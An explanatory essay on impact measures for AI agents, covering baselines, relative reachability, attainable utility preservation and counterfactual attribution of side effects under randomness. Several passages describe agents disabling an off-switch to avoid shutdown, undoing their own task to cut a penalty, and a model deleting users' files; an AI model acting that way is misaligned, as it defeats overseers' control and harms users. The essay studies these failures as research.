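# Defining which side effects an agent caused when outcomes are random

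## What it means to ask which side effects an agent caused

In research on artificial agents, a side effect is a change an agent causes that its task did not require and its designer did not ask for. In the usual example, described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because the straight path is the quickest and the reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks.

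An impact measure is a penalty that designers add to an agent's reward to discourage side effects. The penalty should exclude changes the agent did not cause, such as the wind blowing over a vase. Designing an impact measure therefore requires a way to determine which changes the agent caused. This is easy when the world is predictable and the agent is alone in it, but much harder when outcomes are random or other agents are acting in the same environment.

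### Why designers penalise change

A designer can subtract reward for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such mishap in advance. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) connect this difficulty with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes discussed in 1969. The frame problem is how to specify everything that an action does not change.

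One response, described by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, is to split the reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat its surroundings whatever the task. Designers tend to get the task part roughly right, because they built the agent for that task, but the other part has to cover everything else. Because people have already arranged most surroundings to suit themselves, a penalty on large changes can roughly approximate this second part. It can fail because some side effects are harmless and a few are welcome. Victoria Krakovna, in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, doubted that an impact measure could be useful without any information about what people value. Still, how bad a change is and who made it are separate questions, and a penalty can fail on either.

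Software agents have side effects too. In 2026 The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in a handful of cases. Running with full access and no sandbox, the model mishandled a directory setting and wiped the home directory. OpenAI had noted in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, that it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent. OpenAI later found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. The file deletions were easy to attribute to the model because nothing else was about to delete the files.

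### The penalised reward

Work on side effects usually models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Krakovna and colleagues write it as a tuple $(S, A, r, p, \gamma, s_0)$. $S$ is the set of possible states of the environment; one state of a house might be "robot in the hall, door shut, vase intact". $A$ is the set of actions, $r$ gives the reward for each state, $s_0$ is the starting state, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. All the randomness in the environment is in $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the probability of each next state given the present state and action. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions.

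Lindner and colleagues give a general form that covers most proposed impact penalties. In slightly simplified notation, the agent receives

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \, d(s_t, b_t).$$

$R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer wrote down. The baseline $b_t$ is the state the environment would have reached by time $t$ in some reference scenario, usually one where the agent does nothing. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and the weight $\lambda \geq 0$ sets how heavily to penalize that deviation.

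Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for making a delivery by the straight path, which breaks a vase, and 0.9 for going around it. Let $d$ be 1 if the vase is broken in the actual state but intact in the baseline, and 0 otherwise, and subtract the penalty $\lambda d$ once, at the end. With $\lambda = 0.05$ the robot takes the straight path, because 1 − 0.05 is more than 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it goes around. In an environment where every route disturbs something, a large enough $\lambda$ will keep the robot from moving at all.

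That trade-off also occurs with language models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that grant one another favours, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. A penalty on favours that hurt the absent team cut the rate of harm among what the paper calls trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also became less helpful, with the share of favours they granted falling from 77.5% to 70.5%. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that is adjusted while the agent runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

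The baseline is the important term for questions of causation. Without one, a designer could penalise any distance from the initial state, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that the agent would then resist every change, including those that nature and other people make. Krakovna and colleagues observed a related failure in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer who will eat it. They rewarded an agent for keeping future tasks achievable, and some of those tasks involved the sushi. Without a baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt about once per episode. With a baseline of inaction, under which the customer eats the sushi anyway, it left the dish alone and went straight to its goal.

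The baseline therefore serves as a theory of what the agent caused. On this view, bad things that happen under the baseline are not the agent's side effects, because the agent did not cause them. Conversely, Krakovna said on AXRP that any difference from the world in which the agent does nothing counts as something the agent caused. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the side-effects literature as choosing a baseline and penalising deviations from it.

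### General effects and actual causes

"The agent caused it" can mean two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) distinguishes claims about what tends to follow from a kind of event, such as "drowsy driving causes crashes", from claims about particular events, such as "the drought caused the famine".

The general effect of an agent's act in a random environment is the difference it makes to the probabilities of outcomes, whatever happens on a given occasion. An actual cause is an event that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion. An act can make an outcome more likely without being an actual cause of it. For example, a robot opens a window, which makes it more likely that a draught will topple a vase, but a cat pushes the vase off its shelf before any draught arrives. An act can also seem to be an actual cause of an outcome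 it made less likely. If the robot moves the vase from a wobbly shelf to a sturdy table, and a lamp then falls on the table and breaks the vase, the move seems to be part of why the vase broke, even though it lowered the chance of that happening.

A penalty might need the general effect because an agent has to choose before it knows how chance will turn out, so it has only probabilities to guide it. Probabilities are also what matters to someone who runs a large fleet. If an act raises the chance of breaking a vase from 0.4 to 0.5, a thousand such acts will break about a hundred extra vases, and the owner can know this without determining whether the act caused any particular vase to break.

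There are also reasons to define side effects by what the agent actually caused on a particular occasion. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who enters a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want the agent not to interfere with the person in those 10% of cases, and not to break the vase in the other 90%. Comparing averages cannot guarantee this, because the agent could turn the person away every time and break the vase itself on a random 10% of occasions, leaving the chance of a broken vase unchanged. A penalty that detects this has to compare what the agent did with what would otherwise have happened on the same occasion, given the same chance events. Krakovna and colleagues suggest fixing the random seed, the number from which a simulator generates all its chance events, but they do not see how to do this in practice outside a simulation.

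Attribution after the fact is also useful for repair. In one experiment in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, an automatic check used a counterfactual comparison to show the agents which pieces of code had led to broken tests. Knowing that such edits tend to break things would not be enough to identify the code that broke those particular tests.

### Structural causal models

An MDP gives the probability of each next state under each action, but it does not determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently and everything else, including luck, had stayed the same. A structural causal model does determine this. It consists of variables, an equation for each variable the model explains, and noise terms that stand for chance and everything else the model leaves out.

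Two variables are enough for an example. Let $D$ be 1 if a robot opens the front door and 0 if it leaves the door shut, and let $V$ be 1 if a vase in the hall breaks and 0 if it survives. Suppose that the robot opens the door exactly when a parcel is due, and that the vase breaks exactly when the door is open and a gust of wind comes. Then

$$D = U_D, \qquad V = D \times U_V,$$

where the noise term $U_D$ is 1 if a parcel is due, and $U_V$ is 1 if there is a gust. Let the chance of a gust be 0.3, whether or not a parcel is due.

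Both equations are deterministic. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2018) considers writing probabilities into the equations, so that lightning, for example, starts a forest fire with probability 0.8, but he rejects this because it would complicate the definitions. He prefers to put all the uncertainty into the noise, so that once the noise has values, the equations determine everything else. He also compares the equals sign to assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side sets the left-hand side, not the reverse.

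An intervention sets a variable to a value by replacing its equation and leaving the other equations alone. We use it to find out what would have happened under a different action. Suppose a parcel was due and a gust came, so the robot opened the door and the vase broke. Replacing $D = U_D$ with $D = 0$ and keeping the gust gives $V = 0 \times 1 = 0$, so the vase would have survived with the door shut. Intervening on the vase does not affect the door. If someone breaks the vase with a hammer, $V$ becomes 1 and $D$ stays as it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) makes the same point with a gas grill. A cook who pours on kerosene and lights it with a match sets the flame without touching the gas knob, and how the meat cooks still depends on the flame.

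The same small model yields both kinds of causal claim. Averaged over the noise, the chance of breakage is 0.3 with the door set open and 0 with it set shut, which is the general effect. Holding the noise at its actual values gives the verdict on this one vase. That verdict is only as accurate as the equations. Halpern accepts that two closely related models can give different answers about what caused what. He counts this as an advantage, because people who disagree about a cause are then arguing over which model better describes the world.

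The reasoning about the gust applied the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without the act. Halpern calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law. The test has problems with preemption and overdetermination. In preemption, one process produces the outcome and thereby prevents another from producing it, as when Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's equally accurate throw arrives. In overdetermination, two or more processes each suffice for the outcome and all run to completion, as when lightning and an arsonist's match both set a forest alight.

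### Three cases

The trouble is easiest to see in three small cases, each with one loss and very few moving parts.

In *Door*, a delivery robot opens a door and a vase breaks. The chance of breakage is 0.5 with the door open and 0.4 with it shut. The case resembles an example of Krakovna and colleagues in which the wind is certain to knock over a vase if the agent leaves the door open, but here the vase might break even with the door shut. Opening the door added 0.1 to the chance of breakage, but this vase might have broken anyway, and the two probabilities alone do not settle whether it would have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) discusses a similar case, which builds on an example by the philosopher David Lewis. Someone turns up a dial that makes a bomb much more likely to explode, and it explodes. Turning the dial looks like a cause,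 even though the bomb might have gone off without it. But turning the dial raises the chance of an explosion much more than opening the door raises the chance of breakage, so it is less clear whether the robot broke the vase or only made a likely accident slightly more likely.

In *Second Robot*, robot A knocks over a vase and breaks it. If A had stayed in its dock, robot B, one step behind on the same path, would have broken the vase a moment later. So A apparently made no difference to whether the vase survived the day, and B never touched it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the judgement that the preempting event (here, A's collision with the vase) is a cause is nearly universal, though Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens dissent. It is less clear what penalty, if any, A should receive for changing the world, since the world would have been almost the same without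 it.

In *Two Spills*, two robots each spill enough fluid into a pond to kill the fish, and the fish die. Neither spill came first or stopped the other from working, so the fish would still have died if either robot had not spilled its fluid. If that excuses both robots, then neither killed the fish. If it excuses neither, it is unclear whether each is responsible for all of the harm or half of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis thought such symmetrical cases unsuitable for testing a theory of causation because people have no clear judgements about them. The designer of a penalty cannot set them aside so easily, because each robot must be given a penalty, even if it is zero.

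## Comparing the world with one in which the agent did nothing

To compare the actual world with one in which the agent did nothing, a designer has to decide when the inaction begins. The agent might never have acted, or it might have acted as it did until a moment ago and then paused. This choice changes what counts as an effect of the agent.

### Never acting, or pausing for a step

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) compare the world with one in which the AI never turned on. They imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI staying off is then a real possibility, so one can forecast what would happen in that case. The AI's impact is the difference between the forecasts for worlds where the signal gets through and worlds where it is blocked.

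Later work replaces the blocked signal with a no-op, an action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Let $s_t^{(k)}$ be the state at time $t$ if the agent follows its own policy for the first $k$ steps and takes only no-ops after that. The two baselines are then

$$b_t = s_t^{(0)} \ \text{(inaction)}, \qquad b_t = s_t^{(t-1)} \ \text{(stepwise inaction)}.$$

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode, so comparing against it counts every difference the agent has made since then. The stepwise baseline instead assumes the agent did nothing only in the latest step, which limits the comparison to the effects of the latest action.

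*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the choice with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will fall and break unless the agent lifts it off, which earns a reward of 50. Under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Suppose the episode lasts 20 steps, the vase would have broken at step 5, and the penalty is $\lambda$ for each later step at which the vase is intact. An agent that keeps the vase safe incurs a penalty of $15\lambda$. An agent that lifts the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt incurs a much smaller one. Undoing one's own effects to reduce a penalty is called offsetting, and here it defeats the purpose of the task.

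*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to remove this incentive. Lifting the vase differs from pausing only at the step when the agent lifts it, which is also when it earns the reward. From the next step on, the vase is off the belt in the baseline too, so the agent gets no penalty for keeping it safe.

But the stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase onto the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, just as it would have been if the agent had paused. By the step when it breaks, the vase was already on the belt in the previous state, so it would have broken even if the agent had paused then, and the agent is not penalized.

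The usual remedy is to simulate the future with inaction rollouts, which start from a given state and run the environment forward while the agent takes only no-ops. The designer runs one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state, then compares them. If the agent has just put the vase on the belt, the vase breaks in the rollout from the actual state and survives in the other, so the agent receives the penalty as soon as it acts. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single future step. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every future step, weighting the comparison $k$ steps ahead by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$.

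Rollouts can greatly change a penalty. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Suppose the penalty tracks the agent's ability to stay switched on, worth 1 per step. Without a rollout, disabling the switch now differs little from pausing now and disabling it at the next step, so the penalty is only 1. With a rollout, disabling the switch is compared with being shut down, so the penalty is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 that they use.

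### Measuring how far the world has moved

A baseline also needs a measure of distance from it. A simple measure asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, but this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many states the agent has made harder to reach. Let $N_\pi(x,y)$ be the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$. The reachability of $y$ from $x$ is

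$$\rho(x,y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x,y)}\big],$$

which is 1 if the agent is already at $y$, 0 if it can never get there, and in between if getting there takes time. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability over all states:

$$d_{\text{RR}}(s_t,b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\rho(b_t,s) - \rho(s_t,s),\, 0\big).$$

For example, take a room with two vases, each either intact or broken, and ignore how long anything takes. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four combinations. After it breaks one vase it can reach only two of them, so the penalty is 1/2. After it breaks both it can reach only one, and the penalty is 3/4.

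Turner and colleagues measure changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. The designer supplies a set of $n$ auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each of them, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursues goal $i$ as well as possible. Writing $\varnothing$ for the no-op, *attainable utility preservation* gives the agent

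$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the auxiliary rewards. The absolute value penalizes the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Turner and colleagues chose to penalize both because an agent that escapes shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from escaping.

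The future-task reward, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives the agent a bonus for leaving the world fit for later tasks. A later task $i$ consists of reaching some goal state, and $F(i)$ is the probability of being given that task. Let $N_i(s)$ be the number of steps that the best policy for task $i$ needs from state $s$. The bonus is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_t,b_t) = \beta\, D(s_t) \sum_i F(i)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_t),\,N_i(b_t))}\big],$$

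where $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks, and $D(s_t)$ is 1 if the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise. The maximum makes the agent wait for an imaginary reference agent that starts the later task from the baseline state. If someone would have eaten the sushi anyway, the reference agent can never finish a task that needs the sushi, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it. This method branches off from the start of the episode. In a deterministic environment it creates the same incentives as relative reachability, and Krakovna and colleagues proved that an agent with no task reward then does best by following the baseline.

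### Early tests in gridworlds

Researchers tested these penalties between 2018 and 2020 in gridworlds, small environments in which an agent moves from square to square. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and distance measure, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scaled the scores so that 1 stood for the desired behaviour and 0 for the undesired one.

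On the sushi belt, relative reachability scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state, because the agent took the dish away from the customer. It scored close to 1 with either inaction baseline. With the vase on the belt, the discounted form of relative reachability did well under the stepwise inaction baseline but scored 0 under the plain inaction baseline, because the agent put the vase back on the belt. The penalty caused this failure, since an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. In a third environment, the shortest path to the goal pushed a box irretrievably into a corner. Relative reachability prevented this whichever baseline was used, while the simpler measure based on getting back to the baseline state never did.

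Turner and colleagues tested the agent in five environments, each with one side effect to avoid: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. They gave the agent 30 random auxiliary goals and deducted 2 points if it caused the side effect, a penalty it could not observe. All the variants below avoided the first two side effects.

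| Variant of attainable utility preservation | Environments it failed |
|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline with rollouts | None |
| Stepwise baseline without rollouts | Off-switch |
| Stepwise baseline with rollouts, penalising losses only | Off-switch |
| Inaction baseline | Rescued vase |
| Starting state as baseline | Off-switch, pallet |

Five random auxiliary goals were enough for good behaviour in the crate environment, even though none of them described what the designers wanted.

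The methods were hard to scale. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. Krakovna and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the future-task reward. In a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory, but an agent using the approximation caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without that reward.

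### A door to shut and a car to steer

After these experiments the stepwise baseline looked like the better choice, and Krakovna said on AXRP that she had thought so too. She changed her mind because of an example similar to *Door*, in which an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. We want the agent to offset this by shutting the door behind it, so that the wind cannot break the vase.

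The stepwise baseline gives the robot in *Door* a bad incentive. Suppose that opening the door raises the chance of breakage from 0.4 to 0.5, that shutting it at once brings the chance back to 0.4, and that the penalty is the absolute change in that chance, which the designer finds with rollouts. The robot incurs a penalty of 0.1 for opening the door. If it then walks away, it incurs nothing more, because the open door is now part of the baseline. If it shuts the door, it changes the chance by another 0.1, so its total penalty is 0.2, twice what it would incur by walking away. If the designer penalises only increases in the chance, the total is 0.1 either way, and the robot has no reason to shut the door. Under the inaction baseline, the penalty is 0.1 if the robot leaves the door open and returns to zero if it shuts it.

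In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues distinguish good offsetting from bad by whether the effect is part of the task. The agent should close the door it opened on the way to the shop, since the open door was only a means of getting there, but it should not break the vase it rescued from the conveyor belt, since keeping the vase intact is the task. They recommend combining the inaction baseline with a task reward that is given in every state where the vase is intact, not just at the moment of rescue.

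Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this. A reward large enough to keep the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to make it ignore harms in the rewarded states. Many tasks have no final state to reward. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being shut down. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a related difficulty. If an agent develops a cure for cancer, people will live longer and do things they would not otherwise have done, and a designer cannot list all those consequences in a reward function. Krakovna agreed that this was hard and suggested resetting the baseline once the task is complete, but thought this "feels a bit hacky".

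Another possibility is to offset only recent effects. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest branching off at the start of a limited window of time. The robot would then shut a door it had just opened, but would not reverse a change it made long ago, which other people may now rely on. Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which. The agent would not undo the effects of reaching its goal, but could undo everything else. This would distinguish the rescued vase from the open door, but it requires causal knowledge that an inaction baseline was supposed to make unnecessary.

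Sometimes doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road, where the car will crash if the agent stops steering at any moment. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. If the penalty covers improvements as well as losses, it also penalizes the agent for staying on the road. Lindner and colleagues point out that comparing with a world in which the agent did nothing from the start does not always help, because the agent may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already moving.

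Rollouts have a similar weakness. If an agent jumps and the simulation then has it do nothing, the agent cannot prepare to land, so the penalty reflects a fall that it would never have suffered. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead. For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a baseline of following the road, but someone who knows what normal operation looks like has to specify any default other than inaction.

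### Baselines for today's software agents

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline in a penalty on actions that make imagined situations worse than pausing would. The baseline is meant to ensure that a single action is not penalized repeatedly and that an agent that does nothing is not penalized at all.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents during evaluation. These evaluations often use just the starting state as the baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Its checker collects every change the agent made, replays those changes in order on the starting state, and flags any that fall outside a list the user authorised.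 Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the checker flagged any change made before the agent asked for clarification. On unambiguous tasks, agents made unauthorised changes in 4.1% of successful runs.

Attribution is easy in such a test because the agent is the only one making changes. If it had done nothing, the system would have stayed in its starting state, and a log of the agent's actions is enough to find what it did. Finding every change still takes some care. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) looked for damage by comparing the whole state of the system instead of checking only the fields named in the goal. On its main task, it found 20 cases of damage by three models, 18 of which the ordinary checker had scored as successes.

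*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) audited the requests that agents sent. On tasks that only required looking up information, an agent working through a command line made changes in 9 of 465 cases, and an agent with ready-made tools did so in 2 of 466. The paper notes that in a business system with automatic rules, a single change can trigger others. A list of the agent's own requests would not include those later changes.

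The starting state doesn't work as a baseline when the environment changes by itself. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) discusses Gaia2, a benchmark in which the environment changes while the agent works and some of the agent's calls fail. As in the sushi problem, checking only the final state shows whether the agent got the intended result, but not whether the environment caused a failure.

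### When someone else would have broken the vase

In *Second Robot*, robot A breaks a vase that robot B would have broken one step later. Under the inaction baseline, A stays in its dock and B breaks the vase. The vase is broken in both worlds from then on, so A's lasting effect is zero. If the designer applies the penalty at every step, A incurs it only for the one step before B would have broken the vase. If B had been an hour behind, A would have incurred an hour's worth of penalty for the same collision.

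The stepwise baseline without rollouts gives a different answer. It compares A hitting the vase with A pausing at that step. The vase is broken in the first case and intact in the second, so A incurs the full penalty, just as it would if B did not exist. This agrees with the common judgement that A broke the vase, but only because the comparison stops before B arrives. Adding rollouts to catch delayed effects changes this result. With Krakovna and colleagues' weights and a discount factor of 0.99, the one step on which the two futures differ has a weight of 0.01, so A incurs 1% of the penalty it would incur without B.

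One could defend a penalty of zero for either robot alone, but it lets the two of them break a vase that would have survived if both had gone around. An impact measure is meant to keep the world close to what it would otherwise have been, and A has done that, since B would have broken the vase anyway. If A took a longer route, it would lose time without saving the vase. The same reasoning excuses B if A is going to break the vase. Two robots with this penalty can therefore both plan to take the straight path, and neither has a reason to change its plan.

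The same thing happens in *Two Spills*. If either robot had done nothing, the fluid from the other would still have killed the fish, so each robot's penalty is zero. A designer could treat the two robots as one agent and use a baseline in which neither acts. The pair would then receive the whole penalty, but the baseline gives no way to divide it between them.

### Small acts that change the weather

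In a chaotic environment, tiny disturbances grow into large differences. This violates the inaction baseline's assumption that an agent which does little will leave the world much as it would have been. A robot that crosses a room stirs the air, and months later the weather differs from what it would have been if the robot had stayed in its dock.

According to Lindner and colleagues, a large $\lambda$ then penalizes every action so heavily that the agent does nothing. A $\lambda$ small enough to let the agent act despite its chaotic effects may also allow genuine side effects. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting the consequences of its actions. It also matters which actions have chaotic effects. A robot loses little usefulness if the penalty stops it from firing a weapon, but it becomes useless if the penalty stops it from moving.

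Armstrong and Levinstein try to solve this by describing the world coarsely. They would choose millions or billions of varied features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if they agree on all of these features, wherever their individual atoms may be. Nobody has to measure the features, because the AI only has to estimate how its own activity would affect them. Writing $V$ for a possible list of values and $X$ for the event that someone turns the AI on, one of their penalties is

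$$\max_V \left|P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \text{not } X)\right|.$$

They hope that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing some of these features.

The formula compares probabilities rather than two particular courses of events, which helps when small actions can have large, unpredictable effects. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter picks Alice, partly because breakfast was apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed who won, but nobody could have predicted this. If Alice's chance of winning was about a half with or without the AI, the penalty is close to zero. The penalty therefore measures the breakfast's general effect and does not count it as an actual cause of the result.

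Taking the maximum difference can miss a large change. With billions of features, any particular list of values is extremely unlikely, so an AI could shift the world from one huge set of possible futures to a completely different one without changing the probability of any single future by much. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of the formula, and adding up the differences over all lists of values would catch such a shift.

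Lindner and colleagues have two objections to coarse features. First, the environment is still chaotic however coarsely it is described, and a small disturbance can affect coarse features too, such as the weather in a particular city. Second, an advanced AI may do better if it can change how it represents the world, and then the designer no longer controls how coarse the features are. The first objection is strongest against a penalty that compares two single courses of events. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities, averaged over every disturbance that did not come from the agent. As of 2021, they knew of no impact measure that did this.

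Even then, the result depends on how well the agent can predict. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI's limited foresight helps separate accidental effects from deliberate ones. An AI that knew exactly how apricots would affect the voter would in effect be choosing the winner, and a large penalty would be reasonable. But if it could foresee the distant consequences of every breakfast, including no breakfast, it would have no low-impact option. The penalty would also need some information about what people value to distinguish an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane.

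### Expected penalties and realised states

Ordinary randomness raises the same choice between comparing probabilities and comparing particular outcomes. If the only feature in *Door* is whether the vase is intact, Armstrong and Levinstein's formula gives a penalty of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for opening the door. Attainable utility preservation gives the same result, before scaling, for an auxiliary goal with a reward of 1 if the vase survives, because each $Q_i$ is an average over everything that might happen next. A robot that leaves the door shut gets no penalty.

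The robot receives a penalty of 0.1 for opening the door, whether or not the vase breaks. This works well to discourage opening the door, but it does not determine which breakages the robot caused. An agent can also break vases without penalty if it keeps the average number of breakages constant.

The alternative is to compare the actual state with a state from the baseline. Naiff and Goel point out that the baseline state in a random environment is a random variable, so the designer needs a way to pick a particular state. The simplest way is to simulate inaction, drawing random outcomes independently of those in the actual world. Suppose the penalty is 1 if the vase is broken in the actual world and intact in the simulated one. If the robot does nothing, the actual vase breaks with probability 0.4 and the simulated vase survives with probability 0.6, so the robot incurs the penalty in 0.4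 × 0.6 = 24% of runs.

Suppose a vase has a 0.4 chance of breaking if a robot leaves a door shut and a 0.5 chance if it opens the door. The robot is penalized when the vase breaks in the actual world but survives in an independent simulation in which the robot did nothing. A robot that opens the door incurs the penalty in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of runs, compared with 24% for an idle robot. The difference is only 6 percentage points, although opening the door raises the chance of breakage by 10. If the penalty applies to any mismatch, including a vase that survives in the actual world and breaks in the simulated one, the idle robot incurs it in 48% of runs and the other in 50%. If the vase instead had a 0.6 chance of breaking with the door shut and 0.7 with it open, mismatches would occur in 48% of runs for the idle robot and 46% for the one that opened the door. The robot would then reduce its expected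 penalty by opening the door, even though this makes the vase more likely to break.

Averaging over many simulated baselines does not fix this. One distance Naiff and Goel suggest is the expected gap between the features of the actual state and those of the random baseline. In *Door*, an idle robot would receive a penalty of 0.6 when the vase breaks and 0.4 when it survives, so its expected penalty is again 0.48.

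Drawing chance events separately for the actual world and the baseline, as the published algorithm for the future-task reward does, also brings back the incentive to interfere. In the earlier example, a person who enters a room knocks over a vase 10% of the time, and a later task needs the vase. Ignoring discounting, the agent gets credit for this task only if the vase is intact in both worlds. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the agent does nothing and 0.9 if it keeps the person out, so it has a reason to keep the person out. The proof that inaction is best does not cover this case, because it applies only to deterministic environments. These errors disappear if both worlds share the same chance events, because an idle agent's world is then identical to its baseline.

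## Whether the harm would have happened anyway when outcomes are random

To compare the actual world with a baseline under the same chance events, the designer has to know what those events were. A simulator can store them. After a real vase breaks, the designer has to infer them from what happened, then work out what they would have led to if the agent had acted differently.

### The same luck with a different act

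The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided this reasoning into three steps: abduction, action and prediction. The steps are easiest to follow in *Door*, where the vase breaks with probability 0.5 if the robot opens the door and 0.4 if the door stays shut.

Suppose one gust of wind blows down the street each day, and its strength is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The vase breaks if the strength is above 0.5 when the door is open, or above 0.6 when it is shut. One day the robot opens the door and the vase breaks.

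1. *Infer the noise from what happened.* The vase broke with the door open, so the gust was stronger than 0.5. Every strength between 0.5 and 1 is still equally likely.
2. *Intervene on the act.* Replace the robot's choice with a shut door and leave the wind alone.
3. *Recompute the outcome.* With the door shut, the vase survives if the strength was between 0.5 and 0.6. That is a fifth of the remaining range, so the chance that the vase would have survived is 0.2.

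Skipping the first step would leave out the evidence that this was a windy day and give 0.6, the ordinary chance that a vase survives behind a shut door.

*Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) gives an example where the same evidence matters. An insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a woman's mammograms, she dies of breast cancer, and a court wants to know the probability that the scans would have saved her. If she died soon after the refusal, her cancer was probably aggressive, and scans would have been less likely to help than if she had died years later. An average over all patients would not account for when she died.

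### Three mechanisms with the same probabilities

The answer of 0.2 assumes that the same gust decides the outcome whether the door is open or shut. An MDP of the hall contains only the two probabilities, 0.5 and 0.4. It doesn't specify how often a vase that breaks with the door open would also have broken with the door shut.

Perhaps the air in the hall is so turbulent that opening the door completely changes how it moves. The outcomes with the door open and with the door shut then behave like independent draws. Even though the vase broke with the door open, the chance that it would have survived with the door shut is still 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

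Or perhaps only the wind's direction matters, not its strength. An east wind blows on 50% of days and breaks the vase only if the door is open. A west wind blows on 40% of days and breaks the vase only if the door is shut, because it shakes the door and the shelf behind it. The other 10% of days are calm. If the vase broke with the door open, the wind was from the east, so the vase would certainly have survived with the door shut.

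Each mechanism divides all days into four kinds:

| Mechanism | Breaks either way | Breaks only if open | Breaks only if shut | Survives either way | Chance it would have survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gust | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Independent draws | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| East and west winds | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |

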